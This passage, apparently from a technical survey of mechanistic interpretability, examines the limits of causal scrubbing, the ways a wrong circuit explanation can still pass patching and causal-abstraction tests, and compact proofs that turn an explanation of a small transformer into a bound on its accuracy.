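The simple account may still be right about copying despite its low first score. Redwood scored predictions of the word that came next, even when induction would predict a different word, because the researchers also wanted to explain when the model relies on induction. The 86% needs some caution too, since the researchers revised the hypothesis after seeing how earlier versions scored.

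### What the method cannot test

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they permit the same replacements. Features that usually occur together are nearly as hard to separate. In Redwood's first attempt at the parenthesis checker, claim 1 left out the condition that the string must start with an opening parenthesis. It still recovered 88%, and adding the condition raised this to 93%. The researchers noted that they couldn't have known from the 88% that something was missing.

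The method also needs examples with matching feature values. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model's output depends on a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at three other positions. The dataset may contain only one such text, which leaves nothing to swap it with. Continuous features have a similar problem because the algorithm requires their values to match exactly. If a node represents temperature, replacing its activation on a 20.0-degree example with one from a 20.1-degree example would be a sensible test, but the algorithm doesn't allow it.

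A more serious limitation is that a false or incomplete hypothesis can score well. For example, some heads in the IOI circuit push against the right answer. A hypothesis that leaves them out may overestimate how much the name-copying heads contribute, and this error can hide the omission of another component that helps produce the right answer.

Ignoring a correlation can also reduce noise. Suppose two irrelevant signals are both +1 or both −1, with equal probability, and the model adds them. The sum is 2 or −2, so its variance is 4. If the hypothesis allows the two signals to come from different inputs, they cancel half the time and the variance falls to 2. The scrubbed model may then perform better than it should.

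### Adding detail to expose a false hypothesis

Redwood gave a more extreme example, in which a model is asked for one bit of a scrambled number. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores zero in both. The model can't unscramble the number, so it guesses in easy rounds, averaging 0.5 points, and answers "I don't know" in hard ones.

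Suppose the hypothesis is that the model gives the correct answer in every hard round, which is false. If the answer to a hard round is 1, the hypothesis allows that round to be replaced with any round in which the model supposedly answers 1. Half the time, the replacement is another hard round, where the model actually says "I don't know" and scores nothing. The other half, it is an easy round where the model guessed 1, which is correct for the original hard round and earns 10 points. The average hard-round score therefore rises from 0 to 5.

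As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis to see whether the score changes much. Here the adversary would add that the type of round matters. Hard rounds could then be replaced only with other hard rounds, and the average would fall back to 0. This large change would show that the original hypothesis left out something important.

This remedy is incomplete because the adversary may want to describe the model with a differently shaped graph, and Redwood did not know how to combine two such descriptions in general. The researchers also suspected that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard, which would probably rule out any efficient method that always works.

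Redwood said that causal scrubbing can't verify explanations the way a proof checker verifies mathematical proofs. The researchers consider interpretability explanations defeasible, meaning that a further argument can overturn one that looked sound, whereas adding a true statement can't invalidate a valid mathematical proof. A high score therefore supports an explanation only until someone points out a mechanism that the explanation ignored.

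### A test with known answers

In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues tried causal scrubbing on small artificial graphs whose workings they knew. One graph added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The correct order had no error, and neither did the order with the first two digits swapped, since swapping them doesn't change any partial sum. As they should in a good test, the scores got worse as the proposed order got further from the real one.

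Another graph computed which of two positive numbers was larger by comparing their reciprocals. A hypothesis that treated the whole comparison as one step, "the first number is greater than the second", passed perfectly. It correctly related the inputs to the output but left out the reciprocals in between. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, replied that causal scrubbing can distinguish such algorithms if the hypothesis spells out the steps. A detailed hypothesis that a network uses quicksort would fail on a network that uses mergesort, while "it sorts the list" would pass on a network that uses either.

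The study's most worrying finding was that a hypothesis could pass while being wrong about the outputs. One graph was supposed to add three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, but it always added 2 too many, so its error was always 2. The false hypothesis said that the final number makes no difference, which allowed causal scrubbing to replace it at random. If the three digits are 4, 9 and 6, the four equally likely cases are:

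| Real final number | Replacement | Correct sum | Graph's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 18 | 22 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 18 | 20 | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of performance. The replacements reduce the error on some inputs and increase it by the same amount on others, which Scheurer and colleagues called cancellation. It is more likely when the original model makes many errors, since a model with no errors cannot improve. They recommended looking at the loss on individual examples, where errors of 0 and 4 would have revealed the problem. Their graphs show that cancellation is possible, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

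Redwood used the average because an explanation that had to match every output would also need to explain any random interference in the model's behaviour, even though that interference may have nothing to do with why the model performs well. Averaging seems reasonable when the question is only about average performance, but it is of little help to someone who wants to know what the model will do on a particular input.

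In response to the study, Shlegeris said that Redwood should have described causal scrubbing differently, as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. The prediction is that making all the permitted replacements won't change the average result. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis has a problem, but a hypothesis that passes this demanding test could still fail another.

Shlegeris suggested that researchers could look for the set of permitted replacements that makes a hypothesis look worst, and compared this to letting an adversary refine the hypothesis. In the adding example, refinement alone wouldn't help, because restoring the final number to the hypothesis leaves the average error at 2. But always replacing the final number with 1, the worst single choice, would raise the average error to 3.

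### A method known for its negative results

A few months after Redwood Research published its post, Shlegeris wrote in a comment on it that the scores were harder to interpret than expected. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. The lower scores Redwood had obtained could mean that the explanations were good enough to be useful, or so incomplete that they were nearly worthless, and Shlegeris didn't know which. Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

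In a later retrospective, Shlegeris still considered the measure the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin", but said the work's main contribution was its negative results about interpretability. The experiments had shown that induction heads were more complicated than many people claimed, and had given mediocre results for the IOI circuit. Redwood gave up its interpretability research partly because of these results. Shlegeris thought few others had adopted the method because it was awkward to implement and made explanations look bad, and because researchers weren't very interested in checking whether their explanations were faithful.

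One commenter agreed that poor scores had put people off but said the method had been used more than claimed. They had written their own version to test an explanation of networks that do modular arithmetic, which held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. All these examples involved toy or very small models, so they don't contradict Shlegeris's claim that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a larger one.

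Researchers also disagreed about whether a complete explanation is the right goal. In a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue published by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, John Wentworth argued that researchers could make progress by finding small sets of variables that almost completely determine others, with a precision of about 99%. Rohin Shah replied that circuit research was already trying to do this, but that nobody could recover 99% of the loss with a reasonably small explanation, even for one piece of behaviour.

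### Use since 2024

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check that a circuit causes a behaviour. In an OpenAI study, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with most weights set to zero so that their circuits would have few connections. They drew heavily on causal scrubbing when deciding how to validate these circuits, but reported that the circuits didn't fully meet its requirements.

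They divided the method into two conditions. First, any two activation values that supposedly mean the same thing should be interchangeable. To test this, they forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. This worked for some tasks but not all, partly because some nodes have more than two meaningful values. In one bracket-matching circuit, a node had three, for positions outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

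The second condition is that any supposedly irrelevant activation should be replaceable with its value on any text from the training distribution. This condition proved much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, so the researchers used mean ablation for their main results. They argued that unusual average values should hurt a circuit's performance far more often than help it, and confirmed that removing a circuit from the full model destroyed the model's performance on the task.

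Gao and colleagues also found that activation patching between paired prompts gave better scores but less satisfying circuits. In one task, the model had to remember whether a variable in code held a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching left the name intact and missed the part of the circuit that copies it, which the circuit found with mean ablation included. They still considered some version of causal scrubbing necessary for full confidence that a circuit is faithful.

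## How a wrong explanation can pass an intervention test

Researchers who use patching, causal abstraction or causal scrubbing all reason from a passed test to a conclusion in much the same way. For the IOI task, the argument might go like this:

1. If GPT-2 small records the order of the two names along a certain direction in its activations, then copying the value along that direction from a sentence with the names swapped will make the model favour the wrong name.
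2. Researchers copy the value, and the model favours the wrong name.
3. Therefore, GPT-2 small records the order of the names along that direction.

The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. Logicians call this error affirming the consequent. For example, rain would make the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained. Scientists still argue this way, and it is reasonable when the predicted result would be surprising if the explanation were wrong. The strength of an intervention test therefore depends on how likely a wrong explanation was to fail it. Research since 2023 has found several ways a wrong explanation can pass.

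### Dormant pathways

Most of the patches described so far replace a component's whole activation. But many researchers think networks represent features as directions, so that one activation can hold many features at once. To patch a single direction v, of length 1, they change the activation b by the amount that a second activation, a, differs from it along v:

b_patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction v by training it until patching along it makes the network's output match that of a proposed algorithm.

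*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work through a pathway that is inactive when the network runs normally. Suppose, for example, that an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if Mary comes first in the sentence and −1 if John does, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second would affect the answer if it changed, but it is 0 for every sentence. Replacing the whole activation (−1, 0) with (1, 0) therefore does not change the answer.

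Patching from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 adds √2 v = (1, 1), because the two activations differ by √2 along v. The result is (0, 1). The second number now has a value that no sentence produces, and the answer changes. The diagonal only combines a number that tracks the order of the names with an unrelated number that affects the output, but the patch makes it look as if the network uses the diagonal to record the order. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

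They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the order of the names in the MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0) and in the residual stream just after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

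| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching along the learned direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased it. A matrix maps the activation's 3,072 dimensions to 768 in the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation can't affect the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the learned direction's component in those dimensions, patching lost most of its effect. They could still find such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which suggests that the effect has little to do with anything the MLP had learned.

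Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the order of the names, with effects that cancel unless someone patches only one of them. Makelov and colleagues couldn't rule this out for any given layer. They thought it unlikely to be the general explanation, because they expected to find a direction like this in almost any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

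Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" and argued that a good explanation can fail the test for one. They used a toy network from Makelov et al.'s paper. It turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x), then adds twice the second number to the third to output x. The third number carries the signal, and replacing its value for an input of 1 with its value for an input of 5 changes the output to 5, as it should. But part of the direction (0, 0, 1) is disconnected in the sense above. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8.

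This drop occurs only because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, returns the output to 5. But the dormant-pathway direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 before and after the removal. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test doesn't identify the faithful direction in the toy network, though not quite for the reason they give.

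Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. The MLP patch changed GPT-2 small's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit difference is a better measure, because several components of a circuit often contribute to the same signal, and three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction would probably not work for other facts. If better evidence emerged, they would regard it as a discovery of "latent causal structure" in the network.

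Part of this dispute is about what the explanation claims. It is correct if it claims only that changing the direction shifts the model towards the wrong name. But the −8% for the whole activation is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 small uses this MLP to pass on the order of the names in ordinary sentences.

### Many explanations for one network

Even without a dormant pathway, a test may not distinguish between explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to list the possible explanations and count how many passed. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

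They first looked for circuits by running each possible part of the network on its own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way of interpreting its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have several valid interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when only one is true and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if every activation above 0.3 counts as "true", and AND if the cutoff is 0.7. A researcher can build different algorithms for XOR from these two interpretations.

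Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, the measure used in causal abstraction, and that they couldn't reduce to a smaller match. Both algorithms had some of these matches.

As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

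These are toy networks, and nobody can list all the explanations of a language model. But Méloux and colleagues tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that the map between a network and a given algorithm is not unique. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement under matching interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. For that, researchers also need to divide the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable in the algorithm.

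An explanation can be true without being unique. In the example above, the neuron's activation contains enough information to read off both OR and AND, so both descriptions are accurate. The mistake is to claim that the network computes XOR by one of these algorithms rather than another. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need that claim, and Méloux and colleagues consider this a reasonable position. They compare it to classical mechanics, which has two formulations with different underlying entities but the same predictions.

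The choice of explanation can matter, for example when two explanations predict different effects from the same edit to the network. Passing a test that thousands of other explanations also pass is then weak evidence for any one of them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single one out. Stricter tests might rule out more explanations. For instance, the circuits Méloux and colleagues studied only had to give the right answers when run alone, and didn't have to pass the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit.

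### Maps that can fit almost any network

Causal abstraction needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. DAS normally allows only rotations, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions. But the definition of causal abstraction also permits non-linear maps, as long as they are reversible. To intervene, the researcher applies the map to the activation, changes the part that represents the variable, and then applies the inverse map.

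Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
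- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers interventions that use values real inputs can produce, including values that arise after other such interventions. Roughly, it holds because each activation identifies the input it came from. A complicated enough map can use this to compute the value the algorithm would have computed and then choose an activation that leads to the required output, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

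The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues showed that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by also including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, the input has four parts, and the network must decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. With the most complex maps, interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80% even on randomly initialised networks, though guessing would give roughly 50%.

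For IOI, Sutter and colleagues tried to match Pythia models, a family of open language models, to an algorithm that first works out the order in which the names appear. The models had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, so an explanation of how the model picks the right name passed the test on models that hadn't been trained.

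An obvious reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. When the maps were restricted to rotations, the match to the 410-million-parameter model improved as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply if the maps must be linear, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption that the network represents the relevant features linearly. In their view, this restriction may miss a feature that the network represents in another way, but without it they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

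*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls the assumption of linear maps plausible, because later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. It found no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found such representations in small recurrent networks.

However, even linear maps can pick up something that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives an example with a neuron that has no influence on a model's output. A map's direction can lie at 45 degrees to both this neuron and the direction the model uses for grammatical number, so that the map combines the two into one feature. The geometry is much like that of the diagonal patch described earlier.

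Testing a map on inputs sufficiently different from its training examples can also reveal that it has memorised them. When Sutter and colleagues tested their IOI maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. A randomly initialised network is another useful control, because if an explanation does equally well there, its score can't be evidence of what the real network learned.

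### Effects larger than that of the whole state

In Makelov and colleagues' residual stream results, the learned direction removed more of the logit difference than the whole activation did. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a larger effect mainly reflects how the method was trained, although researchers have often taken it as a sign that the method has isolated a feature more cleanly.

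Suppose Δ is the difference between a network's activations on two inputs, and w is the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each number of the activation. Copying the whole activation then changes the output by about w·Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d, of length 1, changes it by about

(w·d)(d·Δ).

If researchers split the activation into perpendicular directions and patch each one separately, the effects add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction. This is a first-order approximation, which ignores how the gradient varies as the activation changes. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this result, along with the rest of their first-order theory, in the proof checker Lean.

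If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching only along (1, 0), the direction in which the two inputs differ. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has a larger effect, 1.207, because it also changes the second number by 0.354, even though that number is the same for both inputs. Patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects sum to 1. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, again through the dormant pathway.

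DAS usually trains its direction with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training favours directions like the halfway one. To test this explanation, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss. They trained directions on the readout, the last activation before the output, in 14 language models. Replacing the whole readout has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, so they could compare each direction's effect with a known value.

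With cross-entropy, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole readout in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3 times as large as the whole readout's. With a squared error that penalised both overshooting and undershooting the known value, the effect was typically within about 3% of that value. Since the starting directions were the same, this is good evidence that the loss caused most of the excess.

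The researchers considered whether the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation because a second feature in the activation partly cancelled the first. Some of their sentence pairs, for example, changed the subject's noun as well as whether it was singular or plural. But with pairs that changed only singular to plural, the learned direction still had a larger effect in all 84 combinations they tested.

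One published example is a direction for sentiment that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4b in 2024. It scored 109.8% when they patched it at every position in a layer, where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the published score may exceed 100% only because of normal variation. The result is also a poor test of Tanyel and Ayvaz's theory, because Tigges and colleagues trained the direction at the adjective alone, which didn't directly reward a large effect at all positions. The experiments that changed the loss are much stronger evidence.

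Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, first alone and then as the extra effect it adds to copying the state at one other part of the sentence. Use the larger of the two.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this. If it is clearly larger, don't treat the excess as further evidence that the network uses that place.
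3. If the whole state has no clear effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses that place at all.

They also recommend repeating the patch with the attention weights held fixed, to see whether the effect depends on changing what later heads attend to. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classifies a film review that includes the words "I cherished it". Patching the learned direction at "cherished" in layer 10 produced 86% of the effect of replacing the whole review, while patching the whole state there produced about 10%. Holding attention fixed removed 89% of the learned direction's effect, so the direction had worked mostly by changing where later heads attended.

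The check can miss effects that the network produces only through a combination of three or more parts of a sentence. It also measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. And it leaves open, as did the earlier dispute over dormant pathways, whether an effect beyond that of the whole state is an illusion or a real but normally hidden capacity of the network.

### What a passed test establishes

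A passed test establishes at least that a particular intervention changed the output as predicted on the inputs tried. This is causal evidence against any explanation that predicted no such change. Even with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, Wu and colleagues consider an algorithm a faithful explanation only "under the set of interventions we perform".

Other evidence determines whether the test also supports a claim about how the network normally works. There is quite a lot of it for the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small's residual stream. Patching along this direction changed the model's answer in 74.8% of cases, on sentences with names, objects and templates that they hadn't used to train it. Patching the whole residual stream also reversed the model's preference on average, so the effect didn't need a dormant pathway. The direction was close to the one that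 most affects which name the Name Mover Heads attend to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Wang and colleagues had identified heads that turn attention away from the repeated name, and those heads write to this direction.

These results support the claim that GPT-2 small passes information about the order of the names through that point in the residual stream, and that the learned direction captures much of that information. Wu and colleagues obtained a similar result at the same point, with about 70% accuracy.

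The evidence is less clear about which heads produce the signal. Wang and colleagues had singled out two heads in layer 8, but when Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each head's output separately, no single head's direction changed the answer. The two heads together scored less than 20%, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the information is spread across all the heads in the layer. But their measure counts only complete changes of answer, so a head that supplies part of the signal can still score zero.

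## Compact proofs that turn an explanation into an accuracy bound

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about how often a network gives the right answer, and used what they knew about its mechanism to shorten the proofs. The proofs verify the network's performance rather than the explanation itself, but the length of the proof and the strength of the theorem are indirect evidence of how good the explanation was.

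Each theorem has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where t is a random input, l is its correct label, M(t) is the network's output and f is a score. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left side is the network's accuracy, and the theorem states that it is at least b. Unlike a faithfulness score, this compares the network with the task itself.

The proof has two parts. A program, C, computes a number from a network's weights. A mathematical argument, Q, shows that for any network of the same architecture, this number is never higher than the network's accuracy. Running C on the trained weights gives the bound b. Since Q covers every set of weights, a researcher's mistaken idea of the mechanism can lead to a low bound but not a false one. Q is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in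 C.

Two proofs are possible without understanding the network. One shows that accuracy is at least 0, which takes no computation but is uninformative. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but soon becomes impossible as the number of possible inputs grows. The aim is a proof that takes much less computation than running every input and still gives a bound close to the true accuracy.

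### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The models all solve the task in much the same way. From the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input contains 50 and 31, nearly all the attention goes to 50. If it contains 50 and 49, 50 gets only about 77% of the attention that goes to those two numbers. The head copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the largest number normally gets the highest score. Neither the order of the numbers nor the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, has much effect.

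The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) inputs. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

Gross and colleagues' cubic proof, named for the computation it requires, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, needs far fewer cases. It relies on "pure sequences", which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 50, 12, 31, 20, the related pure sequences include 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20. They proved that, roughly speaking, a model that gets all the related pure sequences right must also get the original right. This is because the head's output is a weighted average, which is worst when every free position holds the most harmful number.

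The proof has to restrict the attention weights to values close to those that real inputs can produce. If it allowed any values, the worst case would put no attention on the largest number, and the bound would be 0%. There are only about 87,000 ways to choose the largest, last and third numbers, and the proof assumes the worst order for each instead of checking every order. It also computes the model's five main matrices once and reuses them.

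The sub-cubic proofs need the mechanism to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, the proofs can treat all third numbers well below the largest as one case and assume the most harmful copying among them. They count inputs as wrong if another number is too close to the largest. They also find the direct path's worst effect separately, regardless of which number is the largest.

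| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy, average of 151 models | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |

The models get nearly all inputs right, but the proof can only establish a lower bound of 0.702 on their accuracy.

The savings in computation are larger for longer lists. For the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof still gave an average accuracy bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. The inputs are longer, but the models are still of the same simple kind.

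An engineer would recognise this as formal verification, because it proves an exact property of the whole network for every input in the domain. Most earlier proofs about neural networks covered only small changes to a given input. The proof has one gap, of the kind Leucker and Schallhart warned about, because the argument Q is about real numbers while the program and the network use rounded ones. Gross and colleagues expected that existing methods could bound the difference, but left this to later work.

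### Assuming the worst about what nobody understands

Any explanation leaves out part of what the network computes. Mean ablation replaces that part with average values, and causal scrubbing replaces it with random ones. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a *pessimal ablation*, which sets that part to the values that would hurt performance most.

Suppose the explained part of a model gives the right answer a lead of 2 points, and the unexplained part changes that lead by anything from −3 to +3, with an average of 0. Mean ablation uses the average, so the lead stays at 2 and the model is right. Random replacement draws a value, and the model is right unless that value is below −2. Pessimal ablation uses the worst value, −3, even if it occurs only on a very different input, so the lead falls to −1 and the input counts as wrong. Random replacement estimates how much the unexplained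 part matters on average. Pessimal ablation can badly underestimate the model's accuracy but never overestimates it, so it can be used to prove a lower bound.

Gross and colleagues measured how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting its *unexplained dimensions*, the numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure were right. An unknown function that gives two real numbers for each of 64 inputs has 128 such dimensions. The brute-force proof treats the whole model as one unknown function that scores 64 possible answers for each of 64⁴ inputs, so it has 64⁵, or 2³⁰, unexplained dimensions. The cubic proof leaves only the entries of the five matrices unexplained.

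Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. This suggests that understanding helps shorten proofs, but the number of unexplained dimensions depends on how the researchers divide the model into explained and unexplained parts. The number is also calculated as if their assumptions about the model were true, and only the accuracy bound shows how well the real model fits those assumptions.

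### How small errors lead to an empty bound

Assuming the worst about each unexplained part of a model gives a weak accuracy bound when there are many such parts. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points, and each of 100 unexplained components can shift the lead by 0.1 in either direction. If every shift goes against the right answer, the lead falls by 10 points, so a proof can't count this input as correct. If the shifts are independent and equally likely to go either way, their total is typically about √100 × 0.1 = 1, and the model will almost always be right.

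In a deep network, errors can also multiply. If a researcher knows each of 20 successive steps only to within 10%, the result could be up to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times what the explanation predicts, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

Gross and colleagues had this problem even in one-layer models. Attention in their models depends on a product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation of the whole product had only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately would have taken less computation, but they didn't know how the separate errors combined. Assuming the worst combination gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy trivial.

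Even a part that barely affects the model can do this. One sub-cubic proof simplified the direct path and used a specially designed method to bound the error, which gave a proven accuracy of 63%. With a standard method, the bound fell to almost zero.

Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless noise. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across a network's layers. If they are right, better interpretability research won't always solve the problem, because there may be nothing more to understand.

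### Modular addition

The models in this first study had no MLPs, which are harder to simplify because they aren't linear. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers with an MLP of 512 neurons. The models add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but had checked the description only by trying every input.

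Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. The models represent numbers as angles, at a few different frequencies. For each frequency k (in units of 2π/59), the neurons together approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)),

where φ runs over a full circle, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The right side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve: its weights fix an angle φ and a width, and its activation helps to set the height.

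Researchers can use this explanation to bound the error without trying any inputs. The slope of the relevant curve is never more than 2, so the curve can't move far from a rectangle's height within the rectangle's width. Adding up these limits takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the total bounds the error for every a, b and c.

Yip and colleagues proved that, for the four frequencies in their main model, the error was at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. When they tried every input, the actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound is more than ten times too high because the proof doesn't account for errors that partly cancel when one region has too many rectangles and the next has too few. The researchers knew no quick way to calculate how much these errors cancel.

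They then trained 150 more models. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, as the explanation requires. Together, these 100 models used 358 frequencies, and for 82% of those frequencies the measured errors were all below 10%. The median bound for this group was 40%, compared with 85% for a simple bound that doesn't use the explanation. These bounds cover the error in only one step of the calculation, so they don't give a minimum accuracy for the whole model.

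### Combining rearrangements

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations. The networks receive two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects and have to name the rearrangement that results from combining them. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply those matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that the neurons respond to cosets, which are certain families of rearrangements, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place.

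Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points from a small symmetrical set, for example five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Every rearrangement of the objects also rearranges these points. If the network has matching neurons for every pair, its score for an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one, not on which two rearrangements the network received.

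They wrote a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and computes a lower bound on accuracy:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Find the idealised network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. Because of the symmetry, a single input is enough.
3. For each pair of inputs, compute a limit on how much of this lead the real network could lose.
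4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit.

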